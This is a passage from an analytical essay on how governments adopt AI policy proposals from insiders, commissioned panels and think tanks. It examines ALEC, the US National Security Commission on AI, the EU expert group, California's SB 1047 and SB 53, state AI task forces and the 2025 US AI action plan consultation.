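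When Hertel-Fernandez looked only at bills that became law, committee leaders still relied on ALEC less than other members did, so legislators weren't copying bills only to please business while expecting them to fail. Legislators' own accounts also support the explanation. Gene Whisnant, a part-time Oregon representative whose staff were his wife and an aide, both part-time, called ALEC "a great resource".

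The study cannot prove that the help caused the laws. It compares legislators who differed in many ways, and a committee leader may use fewer model bills because of seniority or because party leaders set the agenda. The record covers only one year. ALEC compiled it, but for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the listed proposals in the ten states to real legislation. ALEC also offers much more than text. Its corporate members often pay for legislators to attend conferences, where they meet company representatives at baseball games and cigar parties, and some of the effect may come from friendships formed there.

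Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on committee leaders, who can do more with the same help, but Hertel-Fernandez found that committee leaders used ALEC's bills less. Both could be right, because committee leaders may be the most valuable legislators to help but also need help least. Hertel-Fernandez measured the share of each legislator's bills that came from ALEC, not how much effort ALEC spent on each legislator.

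A later study gives a better idea of the scale. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin) compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that legislators had based 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws on the proposals. If the laws are a subset of the bills, about 15 per cent passed. That rate is unremarkable, so ready-made text may help more with getting a proposal introduced than with getting it passed.

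An organization needs a good working relationship with policymakers to help them draft proposals, but it doesn't need to be part of government. ALEC is outside government, although its membership of about 2,000 state legislators gives it unusually close ties to the people it helps. Think tanks have similarly supplied AI provisions to members of Congress. Officials can, however, show an inside body confidential drafts and ask for changes the same day. Outside text should matter less in a ministry with plenty of its own specialists, but many agencies have been short of AI expertise, so even a fairly small institute could have something officials need.

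### Early knowledge

An adviser with a good idea, a finished draft and a minister's trust can still miss the decision, because governments often settle a good deal before they announce anything. Officials may already know which question ministers will consider, when they will consider it, and which options the finance ministry or the prime minister has ruled out. An adviser who learns these things can write a proposal that fits them.

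Suppose a ministry plans to decide in six weeks how companies should report AI accidents, and the finance ministry has refused to pay for a new agency. Within a month, an adviser inside the ministry delivers a two-page proposal to give the job to an existing regulator. A think tank that doesn't know about the deadline or the refusal spends half a year on an excellent report recommending a new agency. The report appears after the ministry has made its decision, and the ministry could not have accepted the main recommendation anyway.

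Even a well-informed outsider has to guess at requirements that an insider may know, and will often miss at least one. If a think tank had an even chance of getting each of the subject, the timing and the limits right, and the guesses were independent, only one proposal in eight would meet all three requirements.

The evidence for this advantage is thinner than the evidence for drafting help. The closest account is Hall and Deardorff's description of "political intelligence", which includes counts of likely votes, advice on procedure and warnings about how others will react. In their account, however, outsiders often give this information to insiders. Lobbyists follow a subject full-time and know people in many offices, so they can tell busy legislators what is about to happen in their own chamber.

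Outsiders can probably find out about a pending decision more easily in Congress than in a cabinet government. Hundreds of members and their staff take part in passing an American law, and many of them talk to lobbyists. When a few ministers and officials decide in private, fewer people can reveal the decision, so an inside adviser has a larger advantage.

Early knowledge also helps some kinds of advice more than others. Craft and Howlett reproduce the Australian scholar Scott Prasser's distinction between "hot" advice, which responds to an immediate crisis, and "cold" advice, which looks ahead and relies more on research. They place ministers' staff, lobbyists and crisis consultants among the sources of short-term advice, and think tanks, academic advisers and expert panels among the sources of long-term advice. An adviser in a crisis has to know what ministers need that day, while a think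 tank working on a longer timescale can prepare a proposal and wait for a policy window.

This advantage depends on being inside government more than the other two do, because some of the relevant facts are confidential. But a government job doesn't guarantee access to the people making the decision, and some outsiders have that access.

A government can give someone early knowledge by commissioning advice from them. When the British government asked Matt Clifford to write an AI plan in 2024, he knew what it should cover and that ministers would have to respond to it. Think tanks writing about AI that summer could not be sure that anyone in government would read their proposals.

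Early knowledge can also raise a body's adoption rate without giving it more influence. An adviser who hears that ministers have already chosen a policy can recommend it and count it as a success. Advisers can also raise their rate by avoiding proposals that ministers would reject. An insider with an adoption rate of 90 per cent may therefore have changed fewer decisions than an outsider with a rate of 10 per cent.

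### Has location stopped mattering?

If insiders are easier to trust, help and inform, they should have more influence than outsiders. But Craft and Howlett argued in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence* (2012) that influence now depends more on the content of advice than on whether the adviser is an insider.

One is the growth of outside advice, for which their 2013 article gives several possible explanations. Politicians may want alternatives to officials they find unresponsive. Problems may have become too complicated for ministries to handle alone, or earlier reforms may have left the civil service less able to give timely advice. There may also be more outside advisers competing for attention.

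The other reason is that advice inside government has become more political. Ministers employ personal advisers who share their party's aims, and these advisers can come between a minister and career officials. In New Zealand, the political scientists Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw found many cases in which political advisers coloured officials' advice with partisan considerations. A career official who works near the minister may therefore have less influence than a consultant who works elsewhere.

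*Externalisation and politicisation in policy advisory systems* (Diamond, 2018) found that British policy-making became more fragmented between 2010 and 2015, and increasingly separate from the work of carrying policies out. Diamond warned that ministers could achieve their political goals this way and still become less able to solve difficult problems. Ministers may accept and announce an outside proposal that does badly later, when officials who had no part in it have to make it work.

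Craft and Howlett are probably right that the office where an adviser works is a poor guide to the adviser's influence. But they offered a new way of thinking about advisers and some hypotheses to test, not a comparison of how many proposals insiders and outsiders got adopted. Governments can buy more outside advice without following it more often. They may also commission a report to justify a decision they have already made.

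Much of the outside advice that Craft and Howlett describe comes from advisers on contract, who are close to government on Halligan's other dimension, control. The growth of outside advice therefore casts much more doubt on the importance of location than on the importance of closeness.

Closeness to decision-makers can also improve a proposal's content. Craft and Howlett expect advice to have influence when its content suits the issue. An adviser who knows the minister's aims, the deadline and the budget can more easily write advice that does, though an outsider with the same knowledge could do equally well. A researcher who compared only the final texts might conclude that content had made the difference, even if access had made that content possible.

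Governments also decide how much to use their advisers. Marciano and Craft (2023), in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, used examples from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to argue that ministers can favour some advisers and sideline others, and that a government with a lot of control may choose not to use it. Because they selected well-known cases, their study does not show how often each happens. Their argument helps explain how a body like the US National AI Advisory Committee can remain established in law while the president's staff take advice from someone else.

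## What became of the proposals of AI bodies that governments set up?

If closeness to government benefits an adviser through trust, drafting help and early knowledge, the effect should be easiest to see in panels that governments appoint themselves. Between 2018 and 2024, the US Congress, the European Commission and the governor of California each turned to a temporary panel of outside experts on AI. Lawmakers later used the work of all three panels but left out some of the largest proposals.

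### The US National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act. Congress asked the commission how the United States should develop AI for defence and national security, and listed subjects to consider, from research investment to the ethics of military use. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one.

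The act placed the commission "in the executive branch". Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed the commission but objected that a body with so many congressional appointees could not belong to that branch under the separation of powers. He said the administration would treat it as an independent entity. The president and Congress therefore disagreed about this adviser's location, in Halligan's terms.

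The commission doesn't seem to have lost any access because of the disagreement. Yll Bajraktari, who ran its staff, recalled that government agencies lent it civilian and military personnel, and that members of Congress and their aides worked closely with it (*Letter from the Executive Director*). Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had led the effort to create the commission, were by 2021 the senior Democrat and Republican on the House subcommittee for cyber and innovative technologies. Stefanik told a conference that March that they had put many of the commission's recommendations into the previous year's defence act and would do the same again, MeriTalk reported. The legislators who had ordered the commission's advice also helped to write the bill that could enact it, so the commission didn't have to look for a sponsor.

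Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other members included Andy Jassy, who later became chief executive of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, senior AI figures from Google and Microsoft, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Tom Simonite's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (*WIRED*, 2021) gives the charter's estimates of a $5 million annual budget and 26 staff. When Simonite asked about the technology industry's influence, Bajraktari pointed out that most commissioners came from outside the industry.

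NSCAI sent Congress proposals throughout its life, whereas most temporary commissions report once, at the end. Its *Final Report* explains that waiting "was not an option" because AI was changing so fast. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, published in March 2020, already had one appendix of legislative language and another on funding, and the interim report in October 2020 followed the same pattern. The final report, in March 2021, ran to 756 pages and included draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president. This was the kind of drafting help Hall and Deardorff described, except that the legislators had commissioned it themselves.

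The defence act suited this method well. Congress has passed one every year for six decades, and legislators attach other provisions to this "must-pass" bill because it is almost certain to pass. A proposal inside it doesn't need a majority of its own. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, and the commission's recommendations became law with the rest of the act. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), the bill was 4,517 pages long, so probably few members had studied the AI provisions.

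#### How many recommendations became law?

The commission said that the fiscal 2021 act included 19 of its recommendations, a figure Simonite repeated. ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on federal contracting, reported the commission's closing statement as "over 19", and the engineering site All About Circuits gave 17. Small differences are normal when legislators rewrite or combine proposals.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, gave a much larger figure. It credited *WIRED* with finding that the commission's recommendations had been "enshrined in over 190 laws this year alone", but Simonite's article contains no such number. The figure also cannot be a correct count of laws. The infrastructure act that President Biden signed on 15 November 2021 was the 58th public law of a Congress that first met that January, so at the time Congress had not passed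 190 laws in total.

The figure of 190 most likely contains a stray zero, since the commission's statement said "over 19". The Batch itself quoted Tara Rigler, a former commission spokesperson, as saying that 19 recommendations were in the defence act. The 190 may instead count separate provisions, or proposals that were still before Congress, but neither article gives such a count. The best-supported figure is therefore about 19 recommendations in one law, plus any that Congress and the agencies adopted later.

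That law also created the National AI Initiative Office, but the provision came from a bill that leaders of the House science committee had introduced in March 2020, not from the commission. Rigler also attributed the State Department's January 2021 decision to form a cyberspace bureau to the commission's concerns. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had asked for such a bureau too, so adding up both commissions' successes would count it twice.

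#### What happened after enactment

Some of the 19 recommendations were modest. One was for the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. Others were to test recruits for computational thinking and to train human resources staff to find people with AI skills. The act also authorised several billion dollars for AI research, but an authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations act, which is part of the third stage of adoption.

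Congress enacted a recommended change to the Pentagon's reporting lines and the Pentagon carried it out, but the change lasted less than five years. The 2021 act had the director of the Joint AI Center, which promoted AI throughout the armed forces, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new office for data and AI, whose head also reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

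The most expensive proposals did much worse. In its final report, the commission asked for federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, with at least $8 billion a year from the Pentagon, according to Defense One (2021). In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer were still urging Congress to reach the $32 billion. The commission also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, with its own leader, to coordinate technology policy across the executive branch, but Biden left office without having created it.

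Bajraktari had expected something like this. Soon after the final report, he told reporters that the commission would use its last six months to get the "low-hanging fruit" carried out, and that he hoped the White House and Congress would take ownership of "the big moves" (Defense Daily, 2021). A defence bill is well suited to changing a reporting line or a training programme, but poorly suited to multiplying civilian research budgets, which other committees control, or to reorganising the president's staff.

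The commission closed on 1 October 2021. That December, in the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to respond to the commission's recommendations (the text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). Each year for two years, the secretary of defense had to tell the congressional defence committees whether he intended to implement each recommendation that concerned the department. If he did, he had to provide a plan and a timetable and list any extra money or legal powers he needed. If he thought a recommendation inadvisable or unfeasible, he had to explain why. He also had to brief the committees at least once a year on progress and on the money spent.

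Section 247 also required the secretary to justify any claim that the Pentagon was "already implementing" a recommendation "through a separate line of effort". Few counts of adoption include this information. It could have helped outsiders separate the commission's influence from the Pentagon's existing plans, but the section required only that the secretary send the answers to committees, not that anyone publish them. British ministers, by contrast, publicly answered all 50 of Matt Clifford's recommendations.

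The duty to respond also applied only to the Pentagon. The White House, which would have had to create the council, did not have to respond, and neither did the civilian agencies. A department can meet such a duty with a well-argued refusal.

Critics objected to both the members' business interests and the direction of the proposals. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued the commission for its records, complained that the commission's recommendations heavily favoured using AI and that it had not proposed a comprehensive privacy law. In November 2021 Congress was still considering two recommendations that would have added restraints. One would have required national security agencies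 and the armed services each to have a full-time senior leader for responsible AI, and the other would have required formal assessments of AI systems' risks to privacy and civil liberties.

The enacted proposals that Simonite described mostly helped the Pentagon get AI staff, technology and authority, which both the Pentagon and the defence committees already wanted. The commission's access and drafts probably explain why these proposals became law within months, but they explain less convincingly why Congress liked the proposals.

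Some of the commissioners and staff continued their work outside government. Four days after the commission expired, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with Bajraktari as its chief executive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, would be its co-chair. The project took up a similar range of subjects but had no official mandate. It was a think tank by the definition used here, and Congress had not asked for its proposals as it had for the commission's.

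### The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, after an open call for members. The group's 52 experts advised the Commission on ethics, investment and policy (Stix, 2021). They included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers, trade unionists and people from industry. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, so the group was advising the institution that would write the first draft of any AI law.

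In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for all AI systems, such as human oversight and transparency. In June it added 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The guidelines were voluntary, and the group did not write legislation. Commission officials had to work out how to turn a word like "accountability" into a duty that a court could enforce.

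The Commission's white paper of February 2020 used the expert group's seven requirements as the basis for duties on "high-risk" AI systems, according to *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021). The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, more than five years after the guidelines. Recital 27 in its explanatory preamble names the expert group and lists all seven requirements.

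That mention is good evidence that the legislators knew the guidelines, but it created no duties, since recitals do not bind anyone. The binding articles adopted some requirements much more fully than others:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act made binding |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
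| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data; privacy stays mainly with existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Records and instructions for high-risk systems; notice to people who are dealing with a chatbot |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, and accessibility for disabled people; no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little; mostly encouragement of voluntary codes |
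| Accountability | Technical documentation, quality management and, for some users, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights |

The largest change was in scope. The group had addressed its requirements to everyone who builds or uses AI, but most of the act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A developer of a low-risk system can ignore most of the seven requirements without breaking the act. This narrower scope partly followed the group's own recommendation that regulation should depend on risk.

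Some of the 33 recommendations also appear in the act. The group had called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, and the act bans "social scoring", though only where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm to the people scored. The group wanted limits on lethal autonomous weapons, but the act exempts military systems. Many of the other recommendations concerned research money, education and data sharing, which an AI safety law could not have enacted. Calculating an adoption rate for the whole list would require tracing these through EU budgets and 27 national governments.

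The act also contains rules that the group never proposed. The chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, came from later negotiations between governments and the European Parliament. The overlap between the guidelines and the act is some evidence of what happened to the group's ideas, but someone who read only the recital could easily credit the group with too much of the law.

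Even the enacted parts have taken time to reach the fourth stage. Under the act, most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

#### Why were these guidelines used?

Governments, companies and researchers published dozens of sets of AI principles in the late 2010s, but few had any identifiable effect on policy. Stix looked for an explanation in how the expert group worked and identified three features.

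The group's members came from many fields, and they also consulted the European AI Alliance, an online forum with more than 4,000 participants.

The expert group also asked for comments later than most organizations that write AI principles, which consult the public before they start writing, if at all. It published a draft about half a year into its work, took comments and revised the text. In June 2019, two months after the final guidelines came out, the Commission began a trial of the accompanying checklist. It held 50 day-long interviews with companies, ran one survey for technical readers and another for everyone else, and opened a section of the forum for comments. The group published a revised checklist in 2020.

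The last feature was what Stix calls "toolboxes". The group listed technical methods for meeting each requirement, such as testing and research on making AI decisions explainable, and non-technical ones, such as standards, certification and regulation. An official who agreed with a principle could therefore see some ways to put it into practice.

Stix then turned these observations, with slight changes, into a three-part method for writing principles that governments can use. The first part is a "landscape assessment", a survey of the technology, existing law and public understanding before anyone writes a principle. The second is broad consultation, and the third is tools for implementation.

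Stix coordinated the group for the Commission, and so knew it unusually well but also had a reason to think well of its methods. The larger problem is that the article examines one success, without looking for guidelines that had all three features and failed, or that lacked them and succeeded. The group's official position could also explain the result. The Commission had commissioned the guidelines, and Ursula von der Leyen, who became its president in 2019, had promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. Stix acknowledges that when officials began to write it, the guidelines were arguably among the main documents they could use. A university text produced with equally good consultation might not have been used.

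The procedure may still have affected the content. Comments from companies and campaigners can show which proposals will meet resistance, and a checklist that companies have already tried is easier to turn into law. We can't tell from the record how much of the adoption was due to the procedure.

The consultation did not satisfy the critics. Stix cites complaints that industry had too much influence on the group and that too few members came from civil society. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in 2019 that he had helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but that other members had insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. One of Metzinger's red lines was the social scoring of citizens, which the AI Act banned five years later, going further than the guidelines had.

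### California's two bills and the panel between them

The American and European cases have no obvious comparison, because nobody knows what Congress or the Commission would have done with the same proposals from an outsider. California comes closer to providing one. State senator Scott Wiener took two bills on the most advanced AI models to Governor Gavin Newsom, exactly a year apart, and Newsom convened an expert panel in between.

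Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they formally backed it and helped develop it: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Economic Security California Action, a campaign group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation focused on AI. The legislature passed the bill in August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it, while Anthropic wrote after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

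Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

On the same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop such rules: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer. The governor was therefore seeking advice from a panel with at least one leader who shared his view of the vetoed bill, much as Calvert's model would predict.

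The panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report offered principles and supporting evidence but no draft legislation, and took no position on any particular bill. The panel favoured requiring developers to disclose more about their safety practices, creating a system for reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and increasing testing by independent outsiders. It also advised the state to write thresholds that could be updated as the technology changed.

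Wiener had already introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Its early text dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, both of which had been in SB 1047. In July, a few weeks after the panel's final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said that they drew on the report. The final law mentions the working group in its opening findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

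#### What changed between the bills

The panel's support was far from the only difference:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of very large models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
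| Models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Developer may not release them | No such ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, where a violation caused harm | $1 million per violation |

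SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have faced a penalty of $50 million for a first violation that caused harm. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. More importantly, SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing certain models, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they are doing about the risks. Several large developers were already publishing safety plans of this kind by 2025, so compliance would cost them less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

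Newsom had also signed narrower AI bills without a panel. By his office's count, he signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. One required developers to publish summaries of their training data, and another required tools for detecting AI-generated images, video and sound. Those bills provoked less opposition than SB 1047, so the comparison is imperfect, but they suggest he might have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024.

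Mostly the same outside groups helped draft SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and for SB 53 the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The panel published findings that supported part of what these groups wanted, and the groups and Wiener's staff then turned the findings into SB 53.

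Much of SB 53 predated the panel, since SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The panel probably helped by identifying which parts of the vetoed bill a cautious governor could accept, and by giving him a reason to accept them without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. Newsom had appointed the panel himself, so rejecting a bill that followed its report would have been awkward. An independent think tank could have published the same findings, but he could have rejected a bill based on them without that awkwardness.

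This account fits the sequence of events, but so does a simpler one, in which Wiener dropped the provisions that companies disliked most and would have got a signature with or without the panel. California never tried a narrow bill on advanced models without a panel's support, or a bill as strict as SB 1047 with it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the panel's standing from the effect of asking for less.

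SB 53 also omits some of what the panel favoured. The panel had stressed independent testing and suggested legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in AI models, but the law provides neither. Wiener's July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, so they don't cover contractors.

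SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its plan for a public computing cluster depends on the legislature funding it, so that part reached the second stage but not the third. A federal law overriding state AI rules could still end the rest. Congress rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on such rules in 2025 and had not enacted any other override when *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the proposals.

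### State task forces and North Carolina's roadmap

These three panels were unusually prominent, and their members could expect officials to read what they wrote. Most official AI panels have fewer advantages. In 2017, for example, New York City's council created a task force with a legal mandate to recommend how the city should manage its automated decision systems, including when they had harmed people. Critics found the recommendations in its final report weak. As Stix notes, they blamed this partly on the task force's resources, which were too small for a proper survey of the systems the city was using.

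US states have since set up many similar bodies. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 web searches for each of the 50 states to find them. They found AI committees in 31 states, some created by legislatures and others by governors, but found published reports from only 18 of those states. In the other 13, people outside government can't easily tell what the committee proposed, let alone whether anyone adopted it.

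The researchers coded the benefits and risks in the 18 reports and compared the risks with a published catalogue drawn from academic work. The committees consistently gave more weight to benefits. They tended to discuss risks briefly, in general terms, and in isolation from one another. A legislator drafting a bill on, say, errors in welfare decisions will get little help from a report that only mentions "bias" as a concern. The committees' recommendations may still be more specific than their discussion of risks, since a committee can describe a danger badly and still propose a precise rule.

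It is also hard to tell whether a government has adopted general advice, such as Clifford's call for the British government to "procure smartly". The National Security Commission's draft clauses were easier to check because anyone could compare them with the act.

Some evidence suggests that state AI committees influence legislation. Parinandi and colleagues, cited by Migineishvili and colleagues, found that states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. But legislators who are already worried about AI are also more likely to create a committee, so the same concern could explain both the committee and the law. A better test would compare a committee's recommendations with the state's enacted laws, provision by provision.

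North Carolina's plans can be checked in that way, because every recommendation in the *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* it released in July 2026 has a named owner and a date. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the release and four after. They also analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. AI models helped classify the provisions, and people reviewed the results.

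They asked whether people could find out that a state agency had used AI in a decision about them, such as whether to grant a benefit, and whether they could challenge the decision and have it corrected. North Carolina already has rules in effect for tracking which AI systems its government runs. The state also directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right, so a person who receives no notice cannot use it to demand one. Procedures for challenging and correcting AI decisions are still advisory. The roadmap assigns responsibility for filling these gaps, with dates in 2026 and 2027.

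Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish naming who will act and by when from naming the later law, budget line or contract that will make the commitment enforceable. North Carolina did the first by assigning owners and dates. An agency can meet its deadline by publishing a procedure that affected people have no right to use. The researchers also warn that a public roadmap could lead people to trust the government before the protections exist, though they present this as a risk to test, not something they observed.

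Federal experience gives some reason for caution about deadlines. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which the reviewers, using public records, could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent. These were legal requirements, which have more force than a roadmap's recommendations. A requirement that agencies list their uses of AI, first issued in 2020, survived two changes of president. But a 2024 requirement to tell people when AI had affected a decision, and to let them opt out, lasted about a year before the White House budget office removed it.

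## How do independent think tanks get AI proposals adopted?

The panels in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento could expect government readers because someone in government had asked for their reports. Most think tanks have to find their own readers. They can answer a public consultation, offer text for a bill that is almost certain to pass, work closely with the party in power, or hope that ministers invite them to advise.

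### Public consultations

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain, so a small think tank could send in its ideas as easily as Google could. In total, 10,068 people and organisations replied.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, is the most detailed account of these comments. The institute, a Washington think tank that had submitted its own proposals, used AI to extract recommendations from the comments and put them in a searchable database. Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, or 93 per cent. Most of these were very short and negative, and about 95 per cent concerned AI and copyright. The institute selected 721 submissions from organisations as the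 most likely to contain substantive ideas, and found 4,784 recommendations in them. Think tanks tended to write about security and export controls, while the leading AI developers tended to focus on infrastructure and deregulation and to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks.

OSTP released the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the 755 responses that hadn't come from individuals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reviewed it. Their findings and the institute's counts give a fair picture of which requests succeeded:

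| Subject | What respondents wanted | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Nearly all the individuals worried about companies training AI on copyrighted work | Nothing |
| Infrastructure | 1,129 recommendations, many for faster permits and more electricity | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, a larger grid |
| Talent and education | 662 recommendations, including easier immigration for AI specialists | Training and AI literacy, but nothing on immigration |
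| Export controls | 194 recommendations, most of them for stronger or more effective controls | Better enforcement and new controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Privacy | Frequent calls for a national privacy law | No new protections |
| High-risk uses of AI | Many calls for legal safeguards | No general safeguards, but more testing of models |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | Federal agencies should buy only models free of "ideological bias" |

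The number of people who asked for something didn't decide whether it went into the plan. More than 9,000 individuals wrote in, nearly all of them about copyright, and the plan didn't address it. Trump did discuss copyright in a speech on the day of the release, but he argued that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back AI.

CSET concluded that the plan had incorporated many of the respondents' ideas. This is true, but it is weak evidence of influence. Organisations made about 46 recommendations for each of the plan's 103, and these recommendations often contradicted one another. Some organisations wanted tighter export controls, for example, while others wanted easier licences. Almost any plan would therefore have matched hundreds of the recommendations. CSET had also responded to the consultation, according to Just Security, so it was assessing a process it had taken part in.

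Reviewers can also disagree about where an idea came from. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give that state federal money for AI. IAPP counted this among the administration's own ideas. CSET thought it closely matched what several large companies had requested in their comments, and noted that it resembled a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had already considered.

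The institute's database would allow a better test. It appeared in April 2025, three months before the plan, so nobody could have adjusted the list of proposals to fit the result. A researcher could count how many of the think tanks' recommendations appear in the plan, then do the same for companies and universities. This wouldn't prove influence, but it would give think tanks an adoption rate based on all their proposals.

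Inclusion in the plan was also only an early stage of adoption, because the plan had no legal force. The Wilson Center checked the public record up to 27 August 2026 and found that the administration had produced a completed administrative result for seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. It could not verify any progress on the other 33. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, and worse on those that required construction, money from Congress or agreement from companies.

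In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared AI consultations by three other governments and concluded that none of them had really changed its policies in response either. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, received 326 comments in 2024 on AI models that anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry received 73 on a draft AI roadmap, and Australia's industry department received 510 on safe and responsible AI.

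In Colombia, the clearest case, the ministry gave people just over a week to comment on the draft roadmap, then published the final version six days after the deadline. The ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant suggestions, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes.

Australia did the most. It held roundtables and an online town hall, then published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures and answered some submissions individually. Many respondents wanted specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. Its term ended in September 2024.

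The study relied heavily on what governments published about their use of comments, but officials can use a comment without acknowledging it. Anonymous respondents to the American consultation strongly favoured open models, and NTIA's report in July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being. NTIA didn't explain how it had used the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the report or the agency leaned that way from the start.

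Aaronson and Moreno also observed that the few people who answer consultations tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. A think tank with no other access therefore competes with organisations that can both submit a comment and call the official who will read it.

### Text for the defence act

A think tank that wants a federal law on AI has few bills to choose from. Most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has taken place in the annual defence act, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The National Security Commission's proposals became law through an earlier year's version of this must-pass bill.

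The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, is 1,259 pages long. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. They note that Congress has long used the defence act for wider purposes. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to an earlier NDAA. The 2019 act effectively banned the federal government from using certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

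Some proposals are too controversial even for this bill. Shortly before the 2026 act passed, Congress dropped a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. This route probably works best for proposals that few legislators would oppose, such as a new committee, a report or a testing procedure.

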